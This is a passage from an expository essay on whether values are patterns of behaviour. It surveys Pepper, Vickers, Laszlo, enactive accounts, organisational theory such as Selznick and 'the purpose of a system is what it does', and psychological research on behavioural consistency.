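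Pepper added natural selection, which eliminates whatever fails to survive. Among humans, he thought, it now acts mostly on cultures, since better-adapted cultures displace the others. So human values have two sources, satisfaction and survival, and these can conflict. In a severe drought, for example, a town may have to forbid showers. Pepper held that people must give up satisfactions in emergencies, however great the loss, and that intelligent cooperation can keep emergencies rare.

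The philosopher Joseph Margolis asked how anyone could settle such conflicts by observation. Pepper answered with the idea of social pressure, which arises when institutions no longer fit their circumstances. If institutions are too lax to keep people secure, societies generally centralise control, and if they are needlessly strict, societies loosen it. This hypothesis is testable, but governments also tighten control when nothing threatens their people, so a fair test would need to measure danger separately from the government's response. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't show that the conflict ought to end the way it predicts.

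Observation can still count against a norm. In remarks written shortly before he died in 1972, Pepper said that the frustrations a norm causes may reveal that it is inconsistent or rests on a false belief about causes. For example, a household that bans evening showers to save hot water may discover that the ban rests on a false belief, because the tank refills overnight anyway.

### Vickers and the revision of standards

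Geoffrey Vickers, a British lawyer, thought that people and institutions mostly try to maintain relations over time, such as a workable balance between what a city spends and what it collects, and pursue particular goals along the way. Being a good neighbour, for example, has no end point, unlike satisfying thirst. The Open University's *Systems explained Sir Geoffrey Vickers* describes him as a practitioner of systems thinking more than an academic. *Systems theory and management thinking* (Checkland, 1994) presents his view as an addition to goal-seeking models of organisations, which tend to obscure how organisations maintain relationships.

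Vickers traced the standards to past experience and communication, which leave people ready to notice some things and not others, to classify them in certain ways, and to judge them by certain standards. He called this set of readinesses an appreciative system. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *TB872*, Vickers explained that the word "appreciation" combines "interest, discrimination and valuation". He added that nearly all communication aims to change the state of this system in other people or in ourselves.

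A summary by the Systems Thinking Alliance divides the process into three kinds of judgement. For example, a city council's engineers measure how fast traffic moves through the centre, which is a judgement about the facts. They compare the speed with a standard of 30 kilometres an hour and find it too slow, which is a value judgement. Then they decide to widen a junction, which is a judgement about what to do.

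After the junction opens, drivers injure several children on a nearby street. The council has always recorded injuries but treated them as a normal part of traffic. Parents now bring photographs to meetings, and a newspaper prints a map of the crashes. Councillors begin to ask about injuries street by street, and come to see a number they accepted a year ago as intolerable. They lower the speed limit. Traffic now crosses the centre at 20 kilometres an hour, and nobody at the council considers this a problem to correct.

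The council has changed what it notices and what it counts as an error, as well as what it does. The device in the room cannot do this, since it can only keep returning to 20 degrees. The standards that the council actually applied would have helped somebody predict both the old speed limit and the new one. A critic might reply that the council wanted its residents to be well off all along, and only discovered that slower traffic served this better. Dewey faced the same objection over the man and his suit. An observer can probably fit some fixed higher standard to any revision if the standard is vague enough, and "residents should be well off" is too vague to have helped anybody predict either speed limit.

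Vickers treats values only partly as patterns. In the passage that Belshaw quotes, he says that communication changes a "state of affairs in our heads". For an individual, this sounds like an account of values as inner states, though the state is a readiness to notice and judge rather than a list of beliefs about what is good. It is harder to say whose head contains the council's standards, because councillors may disagree about why they lowered the limit and still enforce it together.

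### Laszlo's argument from persistence

The philosopher Ervin Laszlo hoped to find standards that people had not simply made up. Parsons had argued that a society needs shared values to last, but Laszlo started from a more general question: under what conditions does anything complex last?

Huchingson (1981), in *Organization and Process*, explains that Laszlo started from the view that atoms, organisms, ecosystems and societies are all systems. In this view, each is more than the sum of its parts, stabilises itself, can reorganise itself, and belongs to a hierarchy of systems within systems.

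According to Laszlo (1981), in *Biperspectivism*, such systems arise as flows of energy keep throwing components together, though most combinations fall apart. Two colliding helium atoms, for example, separate again in about a millionth of a microsecond. But if a third arrives before then, the three form the nucleus of a carbon atom, which is stable. Stable combinations then become the parts of larger ones, up to cells, organisms and the whole biosphere. Human beings are one product of this process, and depend on the systems around them to stay alive.

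In *Notes on the Poverty of Contemporary Philosophy*, Laszlo argued that nobody can tell what is good for people without knowing what people are and how they relate to one another and to the things around them. He dismissed attempts to find out what is good by analysing how people ordinarily talk about right and wrong.

The conclusion appears most plainly in an interview, Schaeffer (1988), *Beliefs about Evolution, Mind, Nature, and Society*. Laszlo said there that actions should have beneficial results in relation to the natural process, and that "the right way is nature's way". He drew fairly specific advice from the conditions for persistence. People should not do anything to the environment that puts the larger system at risk. They should leave the parts of a system relatively free, because a system of this kind needs its parts to develop their potential. They should remember that systems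 evolve together, so one that gains at a partner's expense "must pay a price". He wanted a world order in which small groups ran most of their own affairs and higher levels only coordinated them.

The argument needs another premise, because helping a system persist does not make a practice right. One candidate is that people want the system to persist. This is plausible for the biosphere, since nearly everyone wants to go on living, and it gives them a good reason not to wreck it. But then the value comes from what people want, as it did for Perry, and science only helps them get it. The other candidate is that persistence is good regardless of what anyone wants, and nothing in the physics of helium supports that. Principia Cybernetica's *Evolutionary Values* makes a weaker claim, that nobody can derive primary values from nature but that such values must be consistent with evolution. This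 rules out a few values, such as a duty to have no children, but allows many others.

Laszlo's own examples suggest that a more persistent society can be less free. He told Schaeffer that individuals have more freedom in unstable societies, where a single person with a set of ideas, such as Lenin or Hitler, can have an enormous effect, "for better or for worse". In a stable society, laws and regulations restrict what individuals can change. He also thought that constant instability was too risky, so his theory requires some balance between stability and freedom. It is not clear that the conditions for persistence determine where that balance should lie.

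### Value for a living system

In the enactive approach, which the biologist Francisco Varela helped to found, thinking and perceiving are things a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, rather than the brain's construction of a picture of the world. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) developed an account of value from this approach in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, a chapter published in a book in 2010. They define value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a process that sustains itself, is precarious (it could fail) and generates an identity.

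The basic case is a living cell. It constantly rebuilds the membrane and molecules it is made of, through a network of processes that depend on each other. If these processes stop, the cell no longer exists. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps keep them going, and poison is bad because it disrupts them. Di Paolo and colleagues add that a system makes sense of its world only if it can also detect that things are getting worse and do something about it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this condition. It can also make mistakes, since it will swim towards saccharin, which tastes sweet to us but does not feed it.

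Di Paolo and colleagues argue that labels in an animal's brain cannot make things good for it, though many scientists suppose that evolution has equipped animals with built-in values, perhaps in a special part of the brain that labels things as good or bad. If a mutation made an animal's brain label poison as good, the animal would eat it and die, so the poison would be bad for it despite the label. Di Paolo and colleagues also describe a patient whose doses of a drug rise until he can survive amounts that would kill most people. By then, he would die without them. The drug's value for him has reversed because his whole body has changed.

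They support this with a simulated robot that had two wheels and two light sensors, each either on or off. A procedure modelled on natural selection produced a small neural network that steered the robot towards lights and also output a signal of how well it was doing. The signal rose when the left sensor was on and fell when the right sensor was on. This pattern generally has little to do with success, but the signal was accurate because this robot approached each light with the left sensor constantly on and the right one going on and off, and then circled the light with only the left sensor on.

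The researchers then let the robot's steering change in whatever way increased the signal. If the signal had measured success independently of how the robot moved, the steering should have improved or at least stayed as good. Instead, the robot came to avoid the light in a wide circle, because that produced the highest signal. As the steering changed, the signal gradually stopped indicating what it had before.

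Di Paolo and colleagues accept that a value module can work if rigid wiring protects its meaning, as in some robots with a limited range of behaviour. The experiment therefore shows one way a module can fail, and defenders of value modules still have to explain how a constantly changing brain avoids that failure. In another simulation, each artificial neuron adjusted its connections to keep its activity within a target range. When the researchers swapped the robot's left and right sensors, it first moved away from the light but over time learned to approach it again. The robot had never faced such a change during its simulated evolution, and no separate part of the network signalled that light was good. Its recovery did depend on that evolution, however, which had linked stable activity inside the network to approaching lights.

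This account is still far from explaining values such as honesty or freedom. Di Paolo and colleagues deny that all human values reduce to staying alive. They note that addiction may have a metabolic explanation, but this does not make smoking about survival in the way that breathing is. A person who takes an overdose may want to die while their body works to keep them alive. They suggest that other self-sustaining processes, including social ones, generate their own values. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argue in *Participatory Sense-Making* that an interaction between people can become autonomous to some degree. A conversation that two people keep going out of politeness, when both would rather leave, might be an example. They say it remains an open question how such processes combine into one person with one set of priorities.

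### Does a thermostat have values?

If having a value just means having a regulating standard, a thermostat values 20 degrees. This seems wrong for the same reason that Martin and Lembo's leech example does. Rosenblueth and colleagues can accept the comparison because they were defining purpose and did not claim that a torpedo values its target, but the other four theories are about value, so they need a better answer.

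Pepper agreed with Margolis that selective systems are feedback systems, but restricted the word "values" to those that govern the behaviour of humans and other animals that can learn. This avoids the odd conclusion that a thermostat has values, but he did not explain why learning should turn a standard into a value. Vickers could say that people, unlike thermostats, revise their standards. But a more elaborate thermostat might lower its own setting whenever the electricity bill rose, and Vickers would then have to rely on the fact that people argue with one another about what their standards should be.

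Laszlo had less need to separate systems that have values from those that don't because, as Huchingson reports, he thought that every natural system has some rudimentary inner life, which becomes richer as systems become more complex. Someone who believes this may not mind attributing something like values to very simple systems, but then the word does little to distinguish human valuing.

The enactive reply is more satisfying because it identifies something the thermostat lacks. If the room stays at 5 degrees, nothing bad happens to the thermostat. It does not rebuild itself, its designer chose what it is, and the temperature matters only to the people in the room. A candle flame is a harder case because it melts the wax it burns and can easily go out. But it cannot do anything about a draught, so the requirement that a system detect and counteract threats to itself excludes it. Barrett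 still questions whether being precarious gives a system grounds to value itself. The fact that a system will cease to exist unless it acts does not obviously mean that it cares, and Di Paolo and colleagues rely partly on our own experience of being alive to connect the two.

### Systems that maintain themselves by oppression

The plantation economy that Myrdal described tended to restore itself when tenants challenged it. A tenant who questioned the accounts risked eviction, and crop-lien laws hindered one who tried to sell his own cotton. These different responses both kept tenants dependent on their landlords. By the observer's test, that dependence was one of the system's regulating standards, whatever anyone in the region professed. This seems right as a description, and it shows how a pattern account can attribute to a system a value that few people would admit to.

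Problems arise when a theorist also wants the standard to have authority. In *Facts and Values and Sciences of Value*, Margolis pointed out that thieves and empire-builders also have norms for judging some thefts and conquests better than others. These norms do not show that anyone ought to steal or build empires. To judge that, a person has to consider what should take precedence over everything else. Margolis thought this was a question for moral values, which no science could answer.

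Pepper replied that he knew of no credible evidence for overriding values of this kind, and suggested that natural selection under severe social pressure might do the overriding. But by that standard, he could condemn the plantation only if it failed. If it had grown and displaced fairer ways of farming, he would have had to count it as better adapted. Margolis's position does not help the tenant much either. He held that people can criticise norms only piecemeal, while relying on other norms they accept, and that nearly every serious moral view can survive such criticism. The tenant could appeal to the landowner's professed belief in honesty, but the landowner might give up that belief rather than the money.

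Laszlo could say that the landowners gained at a partner's expense and would eventually suffer for it. Perhaps they did, but the tenants suffered first, and an oppressive system that lasts for centuries is unacceptable the whole time. In *Philosophical Conditions for Sustainable Outcomes to Complex Systemic Interventions*, Rousseau defends Laszlo's search for an order underlying nature and quotes the systems theorist Michael Jackson's warning about the "dangerous authoritarian implication" of applying hard systems thinking to society. Rousseau considers the fear unwarranted because a broader science of nature could find room for consciousness and values. Such a science would not by itself settle whose persistence should count when two systems conflict.

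In *Universal Values in the Light of System Science*, Rapoport describes how the tobacco company Philip Morris suggested to the Czech Republic that smoking would save the state money, because smokers die before they need expensive care in old age. Rapoport observes that, in systems theory, the company belongs to the hierarchy of systems just as its employees do. If whatever sustains a system is a value for it, the company's values include something that kills its customers. Rapoport concludes that it is more useful to ask which values ought to be universal than which ones are.

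Vickers at least explains how an oppressive standard might change, as happened when parents made the council look at injuries. But people can also revise their standards for the worse, and in the cotton South the people with the power to revise them were mostly not the ones being cheated. On the enactive account, an observer has to ask for whom something is good. What sustains the plantation may be bad for the tenant, whose life is also a self-sustaining process, and the plantation's persistence does not make it any less bad for him. But Di Paolo and colleagues offer no way to rank the two when they conflict. The tenant has an excellent reason to want an honest settlement, because he needs the money to feed his family, while the landowner will eat well whether he pays or not.

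## What an organisation's routines show about its values, 1957 to 2025

An organisation's routines can serve an aim that nobody has written down. Many large organisations now publish a list of their values, and an observer can compare the list with whom they hire, promote and punish. The American sociologist Philip Selznick made an early comparison of this kind at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to build electricity and navigation works in a poor part of the South. Besharov and Khurana (2012) summarise his findings in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*. The Authority chose to run its farming programme through local agencies. This looked purely administrative, and it won the Authority powerful allies without whom it might not have survived. But the Authority ended up defending relatively prosperous farmers and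 opposing conservation policies that it was supposed to promote.

### From tool to institution

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), Selznick distinguished an organisation, which is an "expendable tool" for doing a job, from an institution, which people have come to value for itself. He wrote that to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, his test was whether the people involved would discard a structure once it became less efficient. For example, if a county offers a village a faster fire service than its volunteer brigade, villagers who march to save the brigade show that they value it for more than putting out fires, whereas simply accepting the offer would show that it was only a tool to them.

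People keep some inefficient structures because they value them and others because nobody has got round to replacing them, so survival alone is weak evidence of a value. Besharov and Khurana describe both cases in their own universities. Staff follow some old rules that accomplish little, and nobody protests. But people come together to defend the graduation ceremony when it is threatened, which is better evidence of a value than following the rules.

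Selznick also explained how commitments become part of an organisation's structure. At first, leaders recruit a core group who already share its aims, and protect this group from financial and technical pressures while the aims are still fragile. Later they write the aims into rules, lines of authority and channels of communication, so that less depends on the founders' personalities. Eventually most members defend the aims without being told to, and leaders can safely leave more decisions to them.

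A change in structure can also introduce a value that nobody announced. Besharov and Khurana cite a study of American liberal arts colleges that merged their admissions and financial aid offices and began to award aid according to enrolment and financial targets. Aid officers had traditionally protected the colleges' commitment to equal access, but the merger took away much of their independence. A college could make these changes without rewriting its mission statement or its staff becoming any less sincere.

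Selznick's view partly fits both accounts of values. He held that members infuse a structure with value by caring about it, which sounds like an inner state, but he thought their caring would not last without suitable routines. The merged offices show that routines can also work against what members care about.

### The theory people follow

The psychologist Chris Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön studied the same gap in individuals. infed's *Chris Argyris* describes their distinction between an espoused theory, which a person gives when asked how she would act, and a theory-in-use, which her conduct implies. Both have the form "in this situation, to get that result, do this". People are often unaware of their theories-in-use. *Resource papers in action research* explains that each theory has governing variables, values that a person tries to keep "within some acceptable range", much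 like the standards that regulate a feedback system.

Argyris and Schön reconstructed a theory-in-use by asking people to write up a difficult conversation in two columns, one for what everybody said and the other for what the writer thought but did not say. A head of surgery, for example, might say that she welcomes bad news, but write up a conversation in which a nurse tells her that the afternoon list is too long and she answers, "You're all doing brilliantly, let's see how today goes." In the other column she writes, "If I cancel anyone, I'll have to explain it to the board." An observer might infer that her rule is to be pleasant and put off the discussion when someone raises a problem that would mean cancelling operations. The governing variables would be the number of operations and the absence of open conflict. The observer can then predict what she will say to the next nurse and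 check the prediction, preferably against a recording, since people remember their own conversations too favourably.

If the nurses keep complaining, the surgeon might find a more tactful way to put them off. Argyris and Schön called this single-loop learning, because she changes her behaviour but not her governing variables. In double-loop learning she would change those variables, for example by accepting fewer operations, as Vickers's council accepted slower traffic.

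The second column contains private thoughts, so a theory-in-use is a hypothesis about what produces conduct, not just a summary of it. Argyris and Schön (1996) took the same view of whole organisations in *Organizational Learning II*. They criticised the more distant theories of organisational behaviour for not explaining the internal processes that "give rise to patterns of activity" that observers then call an organisation's knowing or learning. Argyris and Schön treated a pattern mainly as something to explain, which is closer to the evidential claim than to the constitutive one.

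### A hospital that puts safety first

A hospital might declare on posters that safety is its first value, but promote staff for the number of patients they treat and send home. An observer who wants to know what the hospital values starts with the accounts.

Last year the hospital spent £3 million on a lounge where patients wait for a lift home, which frees their beds sooner, and £200,000 on preventing infections. Building work costs more than soap, so this difference in spending does not show that the hospital cares fifteen times as much about freeing beds. The government may also have granted the £3 million for that purpose only. An observer would learn more from how managers spend money they can use as they like, and from what they cut first in a bad year.

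Promotions look more damning, since nine of the ten ward managers promoted in the past five years ran the fastest wards. Anyone who wants promotion therefore has a reason to discharge patients quickly, whether or not any director intends this. But a well-run ward may be both fast and safe, and speed can itself protect people, since a patient on a trolley in the emergency department is in danger until a bed is free. The most useful cases are those where speed and safety conflict, as when a manager with a fast ward and many accidents competes for a job with one whose ward is slow and has few.

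The observer then hears that a manager reprimanded a nurse for keeping a feverish man in for an extra night, while nothing happened to another nurse who skipped the second check on a drug. Staff will conclude that keeping the patient in was the worse offence. But the difference may come from what managers notice, because an occupied bed is easy to see and a missed check usually leaves no trace. That explanation no longer holds if managers find out about the missed check and still don't mind.

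A hospital's response to an error can be the most informative evidence of its values. Suppose a ward sends a woman home a day early and she comes back with an infected wound. Schön, in *The Reflective Practitioner*, points out that when an espoused theory and a theory-in-use disagree, the same outcome can be an error under the first and a match under the second. Here the early discharge was a mistake by the standard on the hospital's posters but a success by the standard that earns promotions, and her return is a second success if the hospital counts it as a new admission. The hospital could discipline the nurse, print a leaflet about wounds or lower its discharge targets, but only lowering the targets would reduce throughput. If managers respond to many different errors and always leave the targets alone, they are protecting throughput, though perhaps only because the hospital would otherwise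 go bankrupt.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations, wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it "constantly fails to do". In a 2001 speech he called the maxim a "bald fact" and a better starting point than people's good intentions.

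Beer gave the example of a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the parts arrived. He guessed that for the company this was a way to keep little money tied up in stock, but to him it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He accepted that such examples may be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that an observer imputes a purpose to a system. This makes the maxim weaker than the claim that an organisation's values consist in what it does. If the company has one purpose for its accountants and another for its customers, watching what it does cannot show which purpose is really its own.

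Other people use the maxim to make a bolder claim, that whoever runs a system wants the harm it does. The American blogger Scott Alexander objected to this in April 2025 on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that, by the maxim, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is to cure two-thirds, the purpose of the Ukrainian military is to be stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital and the army are trying to do better and failing, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect. He suggested that people who like the maxim try saying "No system has ever failed at its purpose" instead.

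Alexander answered his readers' replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, which stands for "the purpose of a system is what it does". The most popular reply was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at a hidden one. He agreed that this is worth considering, but objected that the maxim presents it as the only possible explanation. Another reader argued that anyone who continues a system with known results has tacitly accepted those results as its purpose. But people can accept a result without making it the purpose. New Yorkers tacitly accept the carbon dioxide from their buses, though most would be glad to be rid of it.

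Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander*, defends a narrower version of the maxim, which works badly where hard constraints produce the outcome, as in Ukraine, but better where an organisation's own incentives do. A civil service that rewards caution could reward something else, so it is reasonable to understand its purpose partly through the caution it produces. Reddy also distinguishes the goals of individuals from the purposes of systems. Founders, leaders and staff often want different things, and an average of their goals might be something none of them wants. Alexander thinks "goal" and "purpose" are synonyms, and would rather say that the civil service aims at rapid change but has incentives that prevent it.

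The imaginary hospital fits Reddy's description because its directors could start promoting people for low infection rates tomorrow. But this shows only that they could get a different result, and they may never have noticed what their promotions reward.

The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that accompanies a good result. The test is whether an organisation would switch to producing the good without the bad if it could. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would cure the rest if it could. Our hospital would presumably also buy a cheap device that prevented drug errors and slowed nobody down, which would be hard to explain if it cared nothing for safety. But if it refused a staffing plan that would prevent as many errors but reduce throughput by 2 per cent, its conduct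 would contradict the posters' claim that safety comes first more than their claim that the hospital values safety.

Alexander's own test was whether an assumed purpose predicts what an organisation does. Someone who assumes that a cancer hospital wants to cure as many patients as it can will expect it to adopt a cheap policy that raises the cure rate, whereas someone who assumes it wants to cure exactly two-thirds must expect it to sabotage itself as the rate approaches 70 per cent, for example by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that hospitals have especially strong incentives to do better than average. The same test could settle this, since a hospital content to be average would turn down improvements that took some effort.

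Alexander's examples are a serious problem for anyone who identifies an organisation's values with its results, but much less of one for a theory of dispositions, because the hospital's efforts to cure people are also part of its behaviour. It buys drugs, trains surgeons and investigates deaths, and it would do more with more money. A pattern theorist can include all of this and conclude, as Alexander does, that the hospital is trying to cure everyone.

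### A board that disagrees with its members

Alexander's one worry about Sargeant's test was that a charity's conduct may be a compromise between people who want different things, which would leave its purpose unclear. For example, if a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board, staff and donors might all favour paying nothing, while the chief executive opposed it.

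List and Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) why taking the majority view can fail to settle such questions. Suppose the hospital's three directors agree that they should slow down discharges only if early discharge harms patients (P) and the hospital can afford to slow down (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
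| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but different majorities accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q". If the board votes only on the conclusion, it will change nothing. If it votes on P and Q separately and accepts what they imply, it will slow down discharges, although two of its three directors oppose this.

Other voting rules do not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent views the members hold, gives every member equal weight, and settles each proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition. A board can avoid this problem by dropping the last condition, for example by voting only on P and Q. List and Pettit later argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group organised in some such way can be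 an agent with its own attitudes, which an observer cannot work out by taking the members' attitudes one proposition at a time.

An observer who interviewed the directors about slowing discharges might therefore predict the board's decision wrongly, and could not infer from the decision alone that most directors supported it. The board's view still depends entirely on its members' votes and its procedure, so the argument does not require a group mind. The argument also concerns judgements, and values involve more than judgements, since a board can resolve to slow discharges while the hospital keeps promoting the staff who empty beds fastest.

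List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with older results about preferences, which are closer to values. Suppose the first director ranks safety above throughput and throughput above savings. The second prefers throughput, then savings, then safety, and the third prefers savings, then safety, then throughput. The board then votes two to one for safety over throughput, for throughput over savings, and for savings over safety. No single ranking fits all three decisions, just as none fitted the shopper's two baskets of fruit. Someone who saw only the first vote would report that the hospital puts safety first, while one who saw only the last would call the posters hypocritical.

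### Constraint, inertia and stalemate

Suppose a hospital hurries patients home, and an observer wants to know why. The hospital's main insurer may pay a fixed sum per patient, however long the patient stays. If the insurer starts paying for extra nights and the hospital soon keeps patients longer, money was probably the reason. In that case the hospital had little choice, and the observer should ask what the insurer values.

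This kind of explanation can go on indefinitely. A reader told Alexander that a cancer hospital is designed to cure two-thirds of its patients, given its budget. He replied that the hospital wants more money, but that insurers and donors limit its budget, and that above them Congress has other priorities. If every limit counts as part of a design, only the country as a whole has a purpose. It is more practical to take the hospital's budget as given and look at the choices it leaves open, such as whom to promote.

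If the insurer pays for extra nights and staff still discharge patients quickly, the explanation may be inertia: the discharge target may remain on a form that nobody has revised for fifteen years. The observer could show managers how many patients return with infections and give them a new form. Managers who were following a habit should adopt it without much fuss. If they dispute the figures, or drop the target and bring it back under another name, they are defending it, as members defend their institutions in Selznick's account. They may be defending their bonuses rather than an ideal of efficiency, and the hospital would have to tie the bonuses to something else to find out.

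The routine could also be a stalemate. Surgeons may want more operations and infection nurses fewer patients per ward, and the present rate may simply be the result of that dispute. Alexander describes homelessness in San Francisco this way. Some groups try to build shelters, others try to stop the police from forcing people into them, and their efforts partly cancel out, so homelessness lasts longer, though neither side wants it to. One sign of a stalemate is that the outcome shifts whenever one side gains a seat or a budget, even though nobody has changed their mind.

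Factions rarely have equal power, which can make a stalemate hard to recognise. The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* criticises Dan Davies's recent cybernetic account of institutions for giving too little attention to politics and power. If the managers who benefit from throughput also decide whether anyone counts the returning patients, the directors may never see a reason to object. An observer could then mistake the aims of a few managers for a value the whole hospital shares.

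The Tennessee Valley Authority probably had to defend prosperous farmers' interests at first, because it needed allies to survive. It came to value those interests only if it would have kept defending them after its power stations had made it secure.

Even a hospital's posters about its values can sometimes affect what staff do. A nurse who wants to keep a feverish patient overnight can point to one and ask the manager to live up to it. If the manager backs down, the declared value has some authority in the hospital, partly through norms that the staff share, even though the hospital promotes people for something else. The value has very little authority if the manager and the other nurses laugh at the request.

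## Whether people behave consistently enough to have such patterns, 1968 to the present

Anyone who identifies a person's values with a pattern in what the person does is assuming that the person behaves in much the same way from one occasion to the next. A nurse who thinks she knows what her manager cares about after working under him for a year is making this assumption. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the American psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people are much less consistent than this. He reviewed research on traits such as honesty, dependence and self-control, and concluded that what people do in one situation is a poor guide to what they do in a different one.

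Psychologists measure such links with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If two tests of honesty had a correlation of 1, a child's score on one would exactly predict the score on the other. A correlation of 0 would mean that the scores had no straight-line relationship. Mischel reported that scores on personality questionnaires usually had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.3 with what people did. He accepted that a person often behaves the same way when the same situation recurs, but he objected to psychologists inferring broad traits from a few signs and using them to predict behaviour in almost any situation.

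This is a problem for both accounts of values. If there is no general pattern of honest conduct, valuing honesty cannot be such a pattern. Theorists who treat values as inner states have to explain why believing in honesty has so little effect on how people behave.

### Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty

Some of Mischel's evidence came from the Character Education Inquiry, which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran in American schools in the 1920s. According to Fairchild (2006), their research on deceit tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each. The researchers wanted fairly natural situations in which a child could deceive someone without apparent risk, but they also wanted to know exactly what the child had done.

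In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and handed in their papers, which the researchers secretly copied. At a later lesson, the pupils marked their own papers unsupervised, using an answer key. The researchers then compared the papers with the copies to see who had changed an answer. In another test, children had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of solving one version three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096, so three correct solutions in a row were good evidence of cheating.

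To test for stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, which seemed to belong to a puzzle the class was not using. The children put their boxes into a large container at the front of the room, unaware that the researchers had numbered them according to the seating plan. Other tests involved athletics, party games and homework, and the researchers asked children whether they had cheated.

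The average correlation between different kinds of cheating test was about 0.23. A boy who cheated on the vocabulary test might well keep his eyes shut during the puzzle, as the rules required. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a unified trait. They proposed a "doctrine of specificity", which holds that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether the child sees what the conduct implies.

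They also found that individual children's knowledge of right and wrong had no specific relation to their conduct. But a child can know that cheating is wrong without caring about it, so this is weaker evidence against the inner-state account than it seems. A correlation of 0.23 also indicates some consistency between the tests. And the researchers, not the children, decided that the tests all concerned honesty. If a girl changes answers to get good marks but doesn't cheat at a puzzle because she has no interest in winning, her conduct is consistent with what she cares about, though not with a general tendency to cheat.

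### Combining many occasions

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that critics of traits had relied too much on single acts. A single act can mislead, just as a good student may get one exam question wrong because of a headache or odd wording. Epstein had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day was a poor guide to another, but averages over many days were much more stable. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, explain that many passing influences affect what someone does on one occasion, and that a person's consistency may appear only when researchers average over several occasions.

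The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. If the average correlation between single occasions is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* occasions is

*R*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here means the expected correlation between that average and an average over another *k* occasions of the same sort. For ten occasions with an average correlation of 0.23, it is 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75. Five occasions would give about 0.60, and twenty about 0.86. Reliability rises with the number of occasions because averaging partly cancels out the influences peculiar to each one but keeps whatever the child brings to all of them.

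The next act is still hard to predict, because it will have its own influences. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.23, the average of ten would have a correlation of about 0.42 with an eleventh. Even an endless series of tests could not raise this above √0.23, or about 0.48. A teacher with a long record of her pupils' conduct could be fairly confident about which of them would cheat most over a year, but much less confident about which would take a dime on a given day.

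Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that averaging over time is different from averaging over situations. They studied conscientiousness among students at Carleton College, using behaviours such as attending lectures and handing in work on time. When they averaged repeated observations, each behaviour was fairly stable, and sets of observations of the same behaviour typically correlated at about 0.65. But the averages for different behaviours correlated at only about 0.13, so how reliably a student did one of these things was a poor guide to how reliably they did another.

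Epstein's method could still produce a reliable total if researchers combined enough of these behaviours. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach*, interpreted such a total as a summary of past acts. An observer counts two people's dominant acts, calls the person with the higher count more dominant, and expects the difference to continue, much as an insurer expects a driver with many past accidents to have more. In a similar theory of values, valuing honesty would mean performing many honest acts. Because the theory would consider only a person's record, it would have the usual trouble judging people who have had few chances to be dishonest.

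The success of averaging does not favour either account. The average may be stable because a lasting commitment to honesty slightly affects each of the child's acts, or the stable tendency may be all there is to the child's honesty. An average can also hide differences, since two students with the same score for conscientiousness might be conscientious about entirely different things.

### If this situation, then that response

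In research published in 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright studied these differences at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems. Over six weeks, observers recorded each child's behaviour for an average of about 167 hours. They noted how the children responded when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

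Nearly all children are more aggressive when someone teases them than when someone praises them. To allow for this, the researchers compared each child with the camp average for each situation. Suppose two boys had these scores for verbal aggression, where 0 is the average for the camp:

| Situation | First boy | Second boy |
|---|---|---|
| Another child teases him | +2 | −2 |
| Another child is friendly | +1 | −1 |
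| An adult praises him | 0 | 0 |
| An adult warns him | −1 | +1 |
| An adult punishes him | −2 | +2 |

Both boys average 0 overall, so a measure of general aggressiveness would give them the same score. But a counsellor who knew them would keep the first away from children who tease and be careful how she told off the second.

The researchers divided the occasions into two halves and checked whether each child's profile in one half resembled the profile in the other. The correlation averaged a little under 0.5 for verbal aggression and was lower for some other behaviours. Many children therefore had fairly stable "if this situation, then that response" patterns, though far from perfectly stable ones. The children were an unusual group, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to other people.

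Profiles suit a pattern account well. The landowner who pays white people what he owes and cheats Black tenants may have a stable profile, even though he looks inconsistent if we ask only how honest he is. Martin and Lembo's complaint about adding exceptions still needs an answer, since a long enough list of situations could describe anyone's past. Shoda and his colleagues partly answered it by checking each profile against occasions they had not used to construct it.

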